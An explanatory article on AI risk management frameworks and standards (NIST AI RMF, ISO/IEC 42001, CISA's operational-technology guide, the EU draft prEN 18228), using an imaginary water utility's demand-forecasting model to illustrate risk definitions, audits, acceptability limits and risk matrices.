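# Risk management frameworks and shared safety standards for AI, with a focus on critical infrastructure

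## What AI risk management is and the terms it uses

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, judging how likely and how serious that harm would be, reducing the risk, and monitoring what remains once the system is in use. Companies that develop AI do this work, and so do the hospitals, banks, water utilities and grid operators that buy AI from them. Engineers and safety regulators developed much of the method for chemical plants, railways and aircraft. AI specialists later borrowed it along with its vocabulary, which is one reason the same word can mean different things in two documents on the same subject.

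Two texts supply most of the basic terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any industry. NIST and ISO define risk differently.

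### Risk, hazard and harm

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A fault that wets a cellar floor every winter might therefore get a similar rating to one that cuts off a hospital's water once in a century. The word "composite" does not specify how to combine the two quantities.

ISO (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO's notes define an effect as any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, so a demand forecast carries risk whether it might save electricity or drain a reservoir. The European Union Agency for Railways reprints ISO's wording in its glossary entry *Risk*, including a note that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, the possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. NIST's definition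 is closer to ISO's than it looks, since NIST adapted some of its text from ISO 31000 and accepts that the impacts of AI can be positive.

The important difference is that ISO measures risk against objectives the organisation chooses, while NIST measures consequences, including harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. If a utility's only stated objective is cheaper pumping, an AI system that reliably delivers it poses little risk on a literal reading of ISO, even if some customers end up with worse service. A careful user of ISO 31000 would also count legal duties and decent service as objectives, which ISO's notes allow, but someone has to include them.

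The terms harm and hazard come from safety engineering, where harm traditionally means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. NIST also counts damage to civil liberties and rights as harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A full water tank above a street is a hazard even if it never leaks, and the risk it poses depends on the chance of a leak and on who lives below. AI hazards are often less visible, such as a forecast that goes wrong when a sensor fails. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. NIST wants providers to document it because it falls on users and communities.

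Critical infrastructure means the systems and assets a country depends on so heavily that losing them would seriously damage its security, economy, public health or safety. US policy recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, transport, finance and health care. Operational technology, or OT, is the computer equipment that monitors or controls physical things such as pumps, valves and switches. Unlike a billing error, an OT failure can have a direct physical effect, such as leaving a valve open. Some critical infrastructure, such as a bank's payment system, involves little OT. OT is also used outside critical infrastructure, for example in the lift controls of an ordinary office block.

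*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. It uses NIST's definition of risk but limits it to events that harm the safety, security or function of critical infrastructure. It does not cover fairness, bias or the misuse of AI, and refers readers to NIST for those topics.

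### Frameworks, standards, regulations and certificates

People use these four terms loosely, and confusing them can cost an organisation money. The practical way to tell them apart is by who issued the document and what happens to an organisation that ignores it.

| | Who issues it | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Usually a government agency or industry body | NIST's AI RMF | No penalty in itself, though customers or insurers may ask why |
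| Standard | A recognised standards body | ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI | Nothing, unless a contract or a law calls for it |
| Regulation | A legislature, or an authority acting under its powers | The European Union's AI Act | Fines, or an order to take a product off the market |
| Certificate | An auditing body, after checking an organisation or product against a standard | A certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 | Lost business where buyers insist on one |

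A framework is an organised set of tasks that each organisation adapts to its own case. NIST groups the tasks in its framework under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 because it contains requirements, but not against ISO 31000, which contains only guidance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages its AI, and does not prove that a particular model works safely in a particular plant.

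Voluntary documents can also gain force through contracts and law. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and in the European Union a product that follows certain "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the law. A document's title doesn't show how much force it has. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote its framework for bank examiners to use in evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). A bank that disregards it should expect questions from its supervisor. By contrast, CISA and its partners state that every action under their guide on operational technology is voluntary and that the guide overrides no existing legal duty.

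### Safe, secure and trustworthy

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts ISO's definition of a safe AI system as one that, under defined conditions, does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A system is secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use preserve confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter data or software) and availability (authorised users can use the system). The guide for operational technology from CISA and its partners uses "safety" only for functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly.

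"Trustworthy" is the broadest of the three words and includes the other two. NIST breaks it into seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe, in the sense above.
- Secure and resilient: besides resisting attack, the system withstands unexpected events, or at least degrades gracefully.
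- Accountable and transparent: people can obtain information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: operators and users can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in its context.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with discrimination and with bias, whether the bias comes from institutions, from data and computation, or from human judgement.

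Of the seven characteristics, NIST treats validity and reliability as the base on which the others rest, and connects accountability and transparency to all of them. It also expects the characteristics to conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and asks that the choice be open and justifiable. Two competent organisations can therefore follow the same text and reach opposite verdicts on the same system, so "trustworthy" tells a buyer very little unless the buyer also knows which characteristics were tested and against what thresholds.

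### One pump controller, judged three ways

An imaginary water utility has a pumping station that feeds two districts, Northside and Southbank. A machine-learning model forecasts demand in each district and sets the pump speeds.

Suppose the utility has secured the controller well. The controller sits on an isolated network, each engineer has a personal key, and it accepts only software signed by the manufacturer. Then, one January night, a pressure sensor freezes and keeps reporting a low value. The controller speeds up the pump to compensate, nothing independent of the controller stops it, and an old main bursts under a row of houses. The hazard was a pressurised main whose control depended on one sensor, and the harm was the flooding. The controller was unsafe even though it was secure. Nobody had broken in, and the station could have passed a security audit the week before.

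The utility repairs the main and fits a relief valve, a second sensor and a hardwired switch that cuts the motor above a set pressure, regardless of the controller's output. A frozen sensor now stops the pump, and a reserve tank supplies water while the pump is off. But the supplier's maintenance login is reachable from the internet and still has its factory password. The station is safe against equipment faults, bad weather and operator error, but a stranger with the password can read its data, change its settings or lock the staff out. The controller is therefore safe but insecure, and it meets NIST's definition of safe only if the "defined conditions" exclude an intruder. An intruder who shut off the pumps long enough to empty the reserve tank would turn the security problem into a safety problem. CISA and its partners also warn of a more direct route, in which attackers manipulate an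 AI system's data, model or software to get around functional safety measures.

The controller can be safe and secure and still be unfair to Southbank. Suppose the utility closes the login too, and tells the model to minimise electricity costs while keeping pressure above the legal minimum. Southbank has old pipes and few sensors, and its residents stopped complaining years ago, so the historical data understate its needs. Every evening its pressure falls to just above the minimum and showers on the upper floors stop working, while Northside residents notice nothing.

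Whether an assessor would treat this last case as a risk depends on which document they use. NIST names "highly secure but unfair systems" among its examples of undesirable ones, so the AI RMF covers the unequal evening service in Southbank. The guide for operational technology leaves fairness out, so it does not cover the case. ISO 31000 covers it only if the utility counts equal service among its objectives. An operator that used only the operational-technology guide could follow it properly and never discover the unequal service.

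### Where the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" comes from

President Joe Biden titled *Executive Order 14110* (2023) "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The resolution covers only non-military AI and does not bind governments, but it gave the phrase recognition outside US politics.

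The phrase soon lost its official backing in the United States. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (AI Governance Handbook, *US Federal*) and replaced it three days later. The new order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In June, NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the AI RMF's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

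The seven characteristics remained in place after Biden's order was revoked, because NIST had published them nine months before the order was issued. "Trustworthy" has also lasted better than the other two adjectives. In April 2026, well into the new administration, NIST announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page a concept note for a profile (a version of the framework adapted to one field) on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

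### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Recent US federal documents on this subject use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive agencies to use the new terms in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The requirement does not apply to statutes, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

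In the order, SI means what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The pump controller meets that definition. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and a reader who takes an agency's "SI" in that sense will badly misread the document.

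The definition may change, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose statutory language for SI (Jennifer Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026). Dickey, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks the immediate difficulty is managing two vocabularies, because state laws, contracts and company policies still use "AI". California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep the older term. Some federal departments use both terms on the same web pages (Lauren Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

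NIST has begun replacing "AI" with "SI" in the names of its documents and offices. Its programme page now describes work on "trustworthy SI" but still gives a contact address for the NIST "AI RMF Team". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the name CAISSI for the former AI Safety Institute, which was known until recently as CAISI. NIST published a November draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report" (2026). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", the successor to the AI RMF 1.0, for public comment.

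## How an AI risk management framework is organised

The draft framework that NIST released in December 2026 keeps the four functions of version 1.0. NIST had promised in 2023 to complete a formal review by 2028, and its rules change the first digit of the version number only for a major revision. Until NIST finishes the draft, organisations can use version 1.0, which has 19 categories and 72 subcategories. If NIST follows the White House's instructions, it will have to change at least one category, Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity.

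### The four functions, applied to a water utility

Each subcategory in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes a result, such as an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, and leaves the method open. An organisation may use only the subcategories it needs, in any order, though NIST expects most to set up governance first, then map, then measure or manage. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests practical steps and is also voluntary.

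This time, the imaginary utility that supplies Northside and Southbank is buying a model that forecasts the next day's demand and recommends pump settings. An operator in the control room accepts or rejects each recommendation.

| Function | What its categories cover | Subcategories | What the utility has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, accountability, workforce diversity and oversight roles, risk culture, contact with outsiders, suppliers | 19 | An AI policy, an inventory and a named owner for the model |
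| Map | Context, type of system, benefits and costs, components, impacts on people | 18 | A context document and a first go/no-go decision |
| Measure | Choice of metrics, tests of trustworthiness, tracking of risks, feedback on the measurements | 22 | A test report |
| Manage | Priorities and responses, benefits and harms, third parties, monitoring and recovery | 13 | A treatment plan and a signed decision on deployment |

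Govern concerns the whole organisation, so the work starts before any particular purchase. The utility's board adopts an AI policy, the chief executive takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the head of operations becomes the owner of the new model. Staff compile an inventory of AI systems and find that the billing department has been using a chatbot for a year without telling anyone. Under the policy, operators go back to the old pumping timetable if there is a failure by the supplier. The policy also covers the model's eventual retirement, which buyers easily forget.

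To map the model, the engineers write down what it is for, who will use it, what it consists of and whom it could affect. The supplier trained it on data from other towns, none of which had a drought in the years covered, and it depends on a weather feed from a third company. Under Map 2.3, the engineers check whether the data are representative and notice how few sensors Southbank has. They then estimate how likely and how large each impact would be. A forecast that is too high wastes electricity, while one that is too low on a hot evening could drain the reserve tank.

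Mapping ends with a decision on whether to go ahead, including whether the job needs AI. The utility decides to use the model for recommendations but not to let it control the pumps, and to start only after fitting six more pressure sensors in Southbank. An organisation that writes its context document after signing the contract has already made this decision, and will probably just use the document to justify it.

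The utility then tests the model itself, because the supplier's brochure gives only an average error for all its customers, which is of little use for judging Southbank. NIST warns that the company that develops a system may use different risk metrics from the one that operates it, and may not disclose them. The utility runs the model alongside its old method for eight weeks, without acting on the model's recommendations. The average error of 6% seems acceptable, but the error is 12% in Southbank, compared with 4% in Northside. Southbank uses only a quarter of the water, so its error counts for less in the average.

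Measure 2, which covers these tests, is the longest category in the framework. Its 13 subcategories include validity, safety, security, privacy, fairness, environmental impact and whether the tests themselves are effective. NIST also asks organisations to record the risks they cannot measure. Eight weeks is too short to find out whether operators will still check the recommendations after a year of good ones, so the report lists this as an open question. NIST also recommends giving affected communities a way to report problems. A telephone line would achieve little in Southbank, where people gave up complaining years ago, and the utility would do better to go door to door and ask residents about problems.

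In practice, users have to work out much of the Measure function themselves, because experts have not agreed on reliable metrics for many AI risks. NIST is trying to address this with its TEVV-Athlon Framework for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It took comments on the framework until October 2026.

Finally, the head of operations has to decide what to do about the 12%. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The utility avoids the worst cases by ignoring the model's advice for Southbank on days above 30°C, and mitigates the rest by keeping more water in the tank. It accepts a higher electricity bill in return. The contract transfers some of the financial risk by making the supplier pay for damage from faulty forecasts, but the payment would not restore water to households that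 had lost it.

Under Manage 2.1, the utility also considers alternatives that use no AI. A simple rule, such as filling the tank whenever the weather service predicts heat, might deliver most of the benefit at almost no cost, in which case the utility should seriously consider dropping the model. If it keeps the model, the Manage function produces a treatment plan, a list of residual risks, a procedure for switching the model off and a signed decision to deploy. When the supplier retrains the model in July, the engineers have to repeat the tests, because the spring results apply to a model they no longer run.

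The paperwork would have looked just as complete if the utility had accepted the 12%. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. It also admits that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. For example, a head of operations whose bonus depends on the electricity bill would still have a reason to trust the 6%.

### What a profile adds

A profile partly interprets the 72 general subcategories for one setting or technology, so organisations have less to work out themselves. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of settings. The critical infrastructure profile it proposed in April 2026 would provide this interpretation for operators such as the utility. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as large language models or the purchase of AI.

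An organisation can also write a current profile, which describes how it manages AI risk now, and a target profile, which describes how it intends to. It then plans the work needed to close the gap between them. For example, if the utility checks its forecasts once a year but wants monthly figures for each district, it needs to pay someone to produce them. NIST does not prescribe a template for the profiles or the plan.

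The best-known profile is the one for generative AI, which NIST released in July 2024. It covers risks that are "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, according to the scope statement reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. The profile lists twelve such risks, including invented facts and help with chemical and biological weapons. It also suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory of the main framework.

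The utility could ignore this profile at first because the forecasting model is not generative. The profile would become relevant if the supplier added a chat assistant to explain each recommendation in plain English. The assistant might tell an operator that demand will fall because tomorrow is a public holiday, when it is not. The profile calls this confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence. The main framework covers this fault only under the general heading of validity, while the profile identifies it and suggests specific remedies, such as checking the sources a system cites before and after launch. However, the profile predates the wide use of AI agents, so it would offer little guidance if the assistant could also change the pump settings.

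NIST's draft on cybersecurity and AI, IR 8596, is easy to misfile. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, adapt NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An article in the National Law Review describes the draft as building on the AI RMF as well. It has three focus areas:

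- Secure: protecting the AI system's own components. For the utility, that means the forecasting model, its data and the supplier's connection.
- Defend: using AI for cyber defence, for example to spot an intruder on the utility's network.
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI themselves, for example to send convincing fake emails to every operator at once.

NIST published this version of the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in a client note, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, that the profile replaces no existing framework but could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. If it does, a utility that lost customer data might have to explain in court why it had not followed the profile, even though the profile is voluntary.

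### ISO/IEC 42001 and the outside auditor

NIST does not issue certificates for following its framework. A company that wants a certificate usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI.

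The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4, context: decide which AI systems and which parts of the organisation the management system covers, and who has an interest in them.
- Clause 5, leadership: adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and assess the system's impact on people and society.
- Clause 7, support: provide money, competent staff and controlled documents.
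- Clause 8, operation: carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when something important changes.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: monitor results, run internal audits and have senior management review them.
- Clause 10, improvement: correct failures and deal with their causes.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as ISO's standards for quality and information security. Clause 4 is particularly important to buyers because it is where an organisation sets the scope of its management system. The utility could limit the scope to the billing department's chatbot and truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though the management system didn't cover the forecasting model.

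Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas, from AI policy and data to suppliers and information for users. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It works out which controls its own risks call for, compares them with the annex to see whether it has missed anything, and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Part of the utility's statement might look like this:

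| Annex A control | Included? | The utility's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4, impact on individuals and groups | Yes | A bad forecast could interrupt supply to homes |
| A.7.5, data provenance | No | The supplier trains the model |
| A.8.4, communication of incidents | Yes | Residents and the hospital would need a warning |
| A.10.3, suppliers | Yes | The model and the weather feed come from outside |

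An auditor should challenge the second row. If the supplier adjusts the model with readings from the utility's sensors, the utility needs to know where those readings came from and which of them to trust.

ISO does not certify organisations, so the utility hires a certification body, whose auditors normally visit twice. They first check that the documents exist and are consistent, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents require. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. A national accreditation body may check the certifier, and since 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has set out what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do.

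ISO/IEC 42001 requires the utility to assess its risks, and ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on how to do so. Like ISO 31000, it contains no requirements. It follows ISO 31000's general process (set the context and criteria; identify, analyse and evaluate the risks; treat them; then monitor and record) and adds material specific to AI. One annex lists sources of risk, such as opacity and the level of automation, and another matches the steps of the process to the stages of an AI system's life. The standard would help an engineer who has never assessed an AI model to get started.

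### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

On a hot August evening, the utility cannot keep both a bottling plant in Northside and the tower blocks of Southbank at full pressure, and the model has to recommend which to cut off for three hours. Cutting off the plant would cost the utility £80,000 in contract penalties and injure nobody. Cutting off Southbank would cost £3,000 in compensation and leave 900 flats without water, including those of four people on home dialysis, which needs a steady supply.

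The utility cuts off Southbank if it ranks the options by risk to itself, but cuts off the plant if it ranks them by risk to people. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but they are based on different consequences.

Large organisations tend to think in the first way because they have to compare AI risks with all their other risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, explains how to combine the entries in technology risk registers into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the purpose is to express those risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with non-technical risks. This is sensible if a finance director has to weigh a faulty model against a strike. But it records the danger to four dialysis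 patients only as £3,000 and some bad publicity, unless the utility counts supplying water to homes as part of its mission.

The AI RMF gives the patients more protection. Map 5 covers impacts on individuals and communities, and NIST calls for the most urgent priority for any risk of serious injury or death. A utility that followed this guidance would cut off the bottling plant and pay the penalty. ISO/IEC 42001 offers some of this protection. It requires an organisation to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and to separately assess the system's impact on them. It does not rank one kind of consequence above another, and it lets management decide whether to accept residual risk. The utility could probably assess the danger to the patients, document it, accept it and keep its certificate, unless a law prohibited the decision.

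The conflict can also discourage openness. Publishing pressure records for each district would help Southbank's residents, and it would help their lawyers too.

### Does a well-managed organisation produce a safe system?

Anyone who takes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign that an AI system is safe relies on an argument with four premises:

1. An organisation that follows the standard finds the serious hazards of its AI system.
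2. It then chooses controls strong enough to deal with them.
3. Its staff carry out those controls and keep them effective as the system changes.
4. An outside auditor would notice if any of this were untrue.

If all four were true, the certificate would be good evidence of safety. Each holds only under certain conditions, so the argument supports the weaker conclusion that good management makes an organisation more likely to find hazards and deal with them. Good management is also not always necessary for safety, since a hardwired pressure switch protects a water main even if the utility's paperwork is very poor.

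Finding the hazards is harder with AI than with pumps. NIST acknowledges that people struggle to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and that developers often don't know how customers will use their systems. The utility could hold every meeting the standard calls for and never learn that the model treats a dead sensor as zero demand. A structured search still finds more than no search, and a good framework provides for tracking risks nobody foresaw, as Measure 3 does. These are good reasons to use a framework, but they don't show that it will find every hazard, and a single missed one can be enough to burst a main.

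Whether the controls are strong enough depends on the threshold, which the organisation often sets itself. In the bottling plant example, the utility could know about the dialysis patients and still cut off their supply. NIST tells organisations to follow existing legal and sector rules on acceptable risk and to set their own only where none exist. This mostly solves the problem where a regulator has required an uninterrupted supply for dialysis patients. Elsewhere the problem remains, and NIST concedes that a framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable.

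Controls also become less effective over time. Operators stop reading alerts, or the one engineer who understood the model leaves. Conditions change too, and a model trained on old data no longer matches them as well. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating in AI security. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires monitoring, internal audits and corrective action, which can keep controls effective if the checks keep pace with changes to the model. If the supplier updates the model every month and the utility tests it once a year, eleven out of twelve versions go untested.

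The auditor examines the management system by sampling records and talking to staff, and does not have to test the model. The client pays the auditor and can hire someone else next time. Accreditation is meant to keep certifiers honest and competent, and a good auditor would ask for the utility's test report. But if the report gave only the average error of 6%, the auditor would find a complete document, signed on time by the right person. A curious auditor might still ask for the figures by district and discover the 12% error in Southbank, but no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 specifically requires auditors to ask.

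## How risk is estimated and how much is accepted

An organisation's limit on risk has to be set before an auditor can check whether the organisation keeps to it. The European Union's AI Act requires the residual risk of a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps to run a water supply, to be acceptable, but gives no figure for what is acceptable. The most detailed attempt to turn this requirement into a procedure is prEN 18228, a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026.

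CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is for providers, the companies that supply AI systems. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights but not risks to the organisation itself, so the £80,000 penalty the utility would owe for cutting off the bottling plant would not count.

### From a hazard to a decision

Suppose the company that supplies the utility's forecasting model also sells it to 200 towns in the European Union. The company first has to set risk acceptability criteria, the rules for deciding whether it may accept a residual risk. It decides that no single hazard may cause more than one serious injury per 10,000 years of use in a town.

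Next, the supplier looks for hazards and works out how each could hurt someone. The draft separates the hazard from the hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. A risk scenario connects the two:

- Hazard: the model forecasts too little demand when a sensor freezes.
- Risk scenario: a sensor freezes on a hot evening, the operator accepts the low forecast, and the pumps refill the reserve tank too slowly.
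- Hazardous situation: the tank runs dry while a patient on home dialysis depends on it.
- Harm: the patient misses treatment and falls seriously ill.

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a retailer's listing that reprints the draft's definitions, gives two forms of harm: damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. A flooded cellar counts only if it can lead to one of them.

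The supplier estimates the risk from the severity of the harm and its probability, which takes into account the chance that someone avoids it. Suppose a sensor freezes on a hot evening once in ten years, and with only one sensor nobody notices. The operator accepts the bad forecast half the time, the tank then runs dry one time in five, and a patient comes to serious harm in one of ten such cases. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 gives 0.001 serious injuries a year in each town, or one per 1,000 years. That is ten times the supplier's limit, so the supplier judges the risk unacceptable at the evaluation step.

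The supplier now has to reduce it. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, describes the order in which the standard ranks controls:

1. Inherently safe design. The model compares two sensors and stops making recommendations when they disagree.
2. Protective measures. A float switch starts the pump when the tank is low, whatever the model recommends.
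3. Information and training. The manual shows operators what a frozen sensor looks like on the screen.

Warnings come last because they depend on an operator remembering them, even when tired. If the second sensor detects nine freezes out of ten, the residual risk falls to one injury per 10,000 years, just within the limit. The float switch should lower it further, but the supplier needs tests to show by how much.

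The draft also requires criteria for the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Thirty hazards that each just met the supplier's limit would together cause one serious injury every 333 years in each town. VDE explains that the provider may not sell the system if the overall risk is unacceptable. Otherwise, the provider describes the remaining risks in the instructions and keeps monitoring the system after the sale. The supplier expects about 20 frozen sensors a year across its 200 towns, so it has to redo the calculation if 60 freeze in the first summer.

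### Who sets the limit

The draft requires the supplier to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. A competitor could choose a limit ten times looser than the supplier's, justify it in its own file, and still follow the draft.

There are good reasons to leave the number out. The same document has to cover pump forecasts, exam grading and the sorting of job applications, and no single figure would suit all of them. Makers of medical devices already work under the same rule, which appears in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971. A fixed number could also go out of date as the technology improved, and companies might feel free to stop reducing risk once they met it. Setting one would also leave a political decision to an unelected technical committee.

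The last argument also applies to the supplier, whom nobody elected either. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that the original proposal for the AI Act left providers too much discretion over politically charged questions. The draft standard defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society, but the company that interprets those values also has to pay for the second sensor. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower category.

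The comparison with medical devices is also weaker than it looks, because a patient who accepts the risk of a pacemaker gets the benefit too. Southbank's residents bear much of the risk from the forecasting model, but the utility gets the lower electricity bill.

Letting providers set their own limits on acceptable risk is reasonable where a sector regulator has already set a boundary, or where outsiders can see and challenge the providers' criteria. Elsewhere, the objection to this approach is strong. Requiring providers to publish their criteria would address much of that objection without imposing the same numerical limit on every product.

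### Can interference with a right be scored like an injury?

Under the draft, interference with a right is a harm even if the person loses nothing by it. An employee who reads a customer's water records without permission interferes with the customer's privacy, even if the customer never finds out and an assessor can find no damage to measure. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit (the ban on torture is the usual example). Scoring a risk implies that a small enough risk is tolerable, which is hard to reconcile with a right that has no exceptions.

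Assessors have little experience with fundamental rights. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), AI standards are the only product standards under the EU's common framework for product law that have had to include these rights, and including them creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess products.

Money is a poor unit for measuring risks to fundamental rights. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the European Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not quantify the AI Act's impact on these rights, at least in monetary terms. Courts do award compensation for some violations, and an EU court has ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But compensating one person after a violation does not entitle a company to transfer a million people's data unlawfully if it sets aside €400 million.

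Gasiola and colleagues prefer an ordinal scale, which ranks interferences by seriousness without specifying how much worse one is than another. Courts already make such comparisons when deciding whether a limit on a right is proportionate. The researchers recommend assessing severity first and probability second, and argue that the AI Act already leans this way. For example, it bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because of the severity of the intrusion rather than the probability that it goes wrong.

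This approach is sensible for rights that the law allows organisations to limit. The supplier can use a ranking to see that sharing one household's water records is worse than sharing a district's totals. But a ranking cannot show how many shared records are as bad as one injured dialysis patient, so adding the two scores would produce a meaningless total. Probability is also of little use for a problem that happens every day, such as Southbank's low evening pressure.

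The provider may learn more about risks to rights by consulting affected people or their representatives. The companion draft on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists such consultation among several ways to check how a provider has handled those risks. Others include tests in real conditions and review by independent experts.

### Expected loss

For harms that people can count, the usual measure is expected loss. The assessor multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds the results:

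Expected loss = (probability 1 × loss 1) + (probability 2 × loss 2) + …

A one-in-ten yearly chance of a £50,000 repair and a one-in-100 yearly chance of a £2 million flood give an expected loss of £5,000 + £20,000, or £25,000 a year.

The same risk can look reassuring or alarming depending on what the assessor counts as an event, as Gasiola and colleagues illustrate with weather forecasts. The supplier's limit for each hazard is one injury per 10,000 years in a town. Because the model makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, this equals one injury per 350 million recommendations, which sounds even safer. Across 200 towns, however, it is one injury every 50 years, and if all thirty hazards just met the limit, those towns would have one injury about every 20 months.

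Expected loss can also understate how much rare disasters matter. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion has an expected loss of £1,000, the same as a certain loss of £1,000. A large insurer might treat the two alike, but a town that the disaster would ruin should not. Assessing severity first avoids this mistake because the assessor considers how bad the disaster would be before taking its low probability into account.

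### Why a risk matrix can rank hazards backwards

Organisations with little data often use a risk matrix, a grid that turns ratings for probability and severity into a word or a colour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of matrices to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and decades of use. A grid operator might use this one:

| Chance in a year | Loss under €100,000 | €100,000 to €1 million | Over €1 million |
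|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the operator has two AI systems. One helps balance the grid and has a 0.09 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs €100 million. Its expected loss is €9 million, and the matrix rates it medium. The other sends bills and has a 0.51 chance of an error that costs €1.1 million. Its expected loss is only €0.56 million, but the matrix rates it high. A manager who dealt with the high risks first would start with the billing system, although its expected loss is a sixteenth of the grid system's.

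The main fault is that the right-hand column has no upper limit, so losses of €1.1 million and €100 million get the same rating. With more columns, if each band covered a factor of ten and the rating rose by one step per band, the matrix could rank two hazards in the wrong order only when the larger expected loss was less than ten times the smaller. For instance, a 9% chance of losing €9 million (expected loss €810,000) would still rank below an 11% chance of losing €1.1 million (€121,000).

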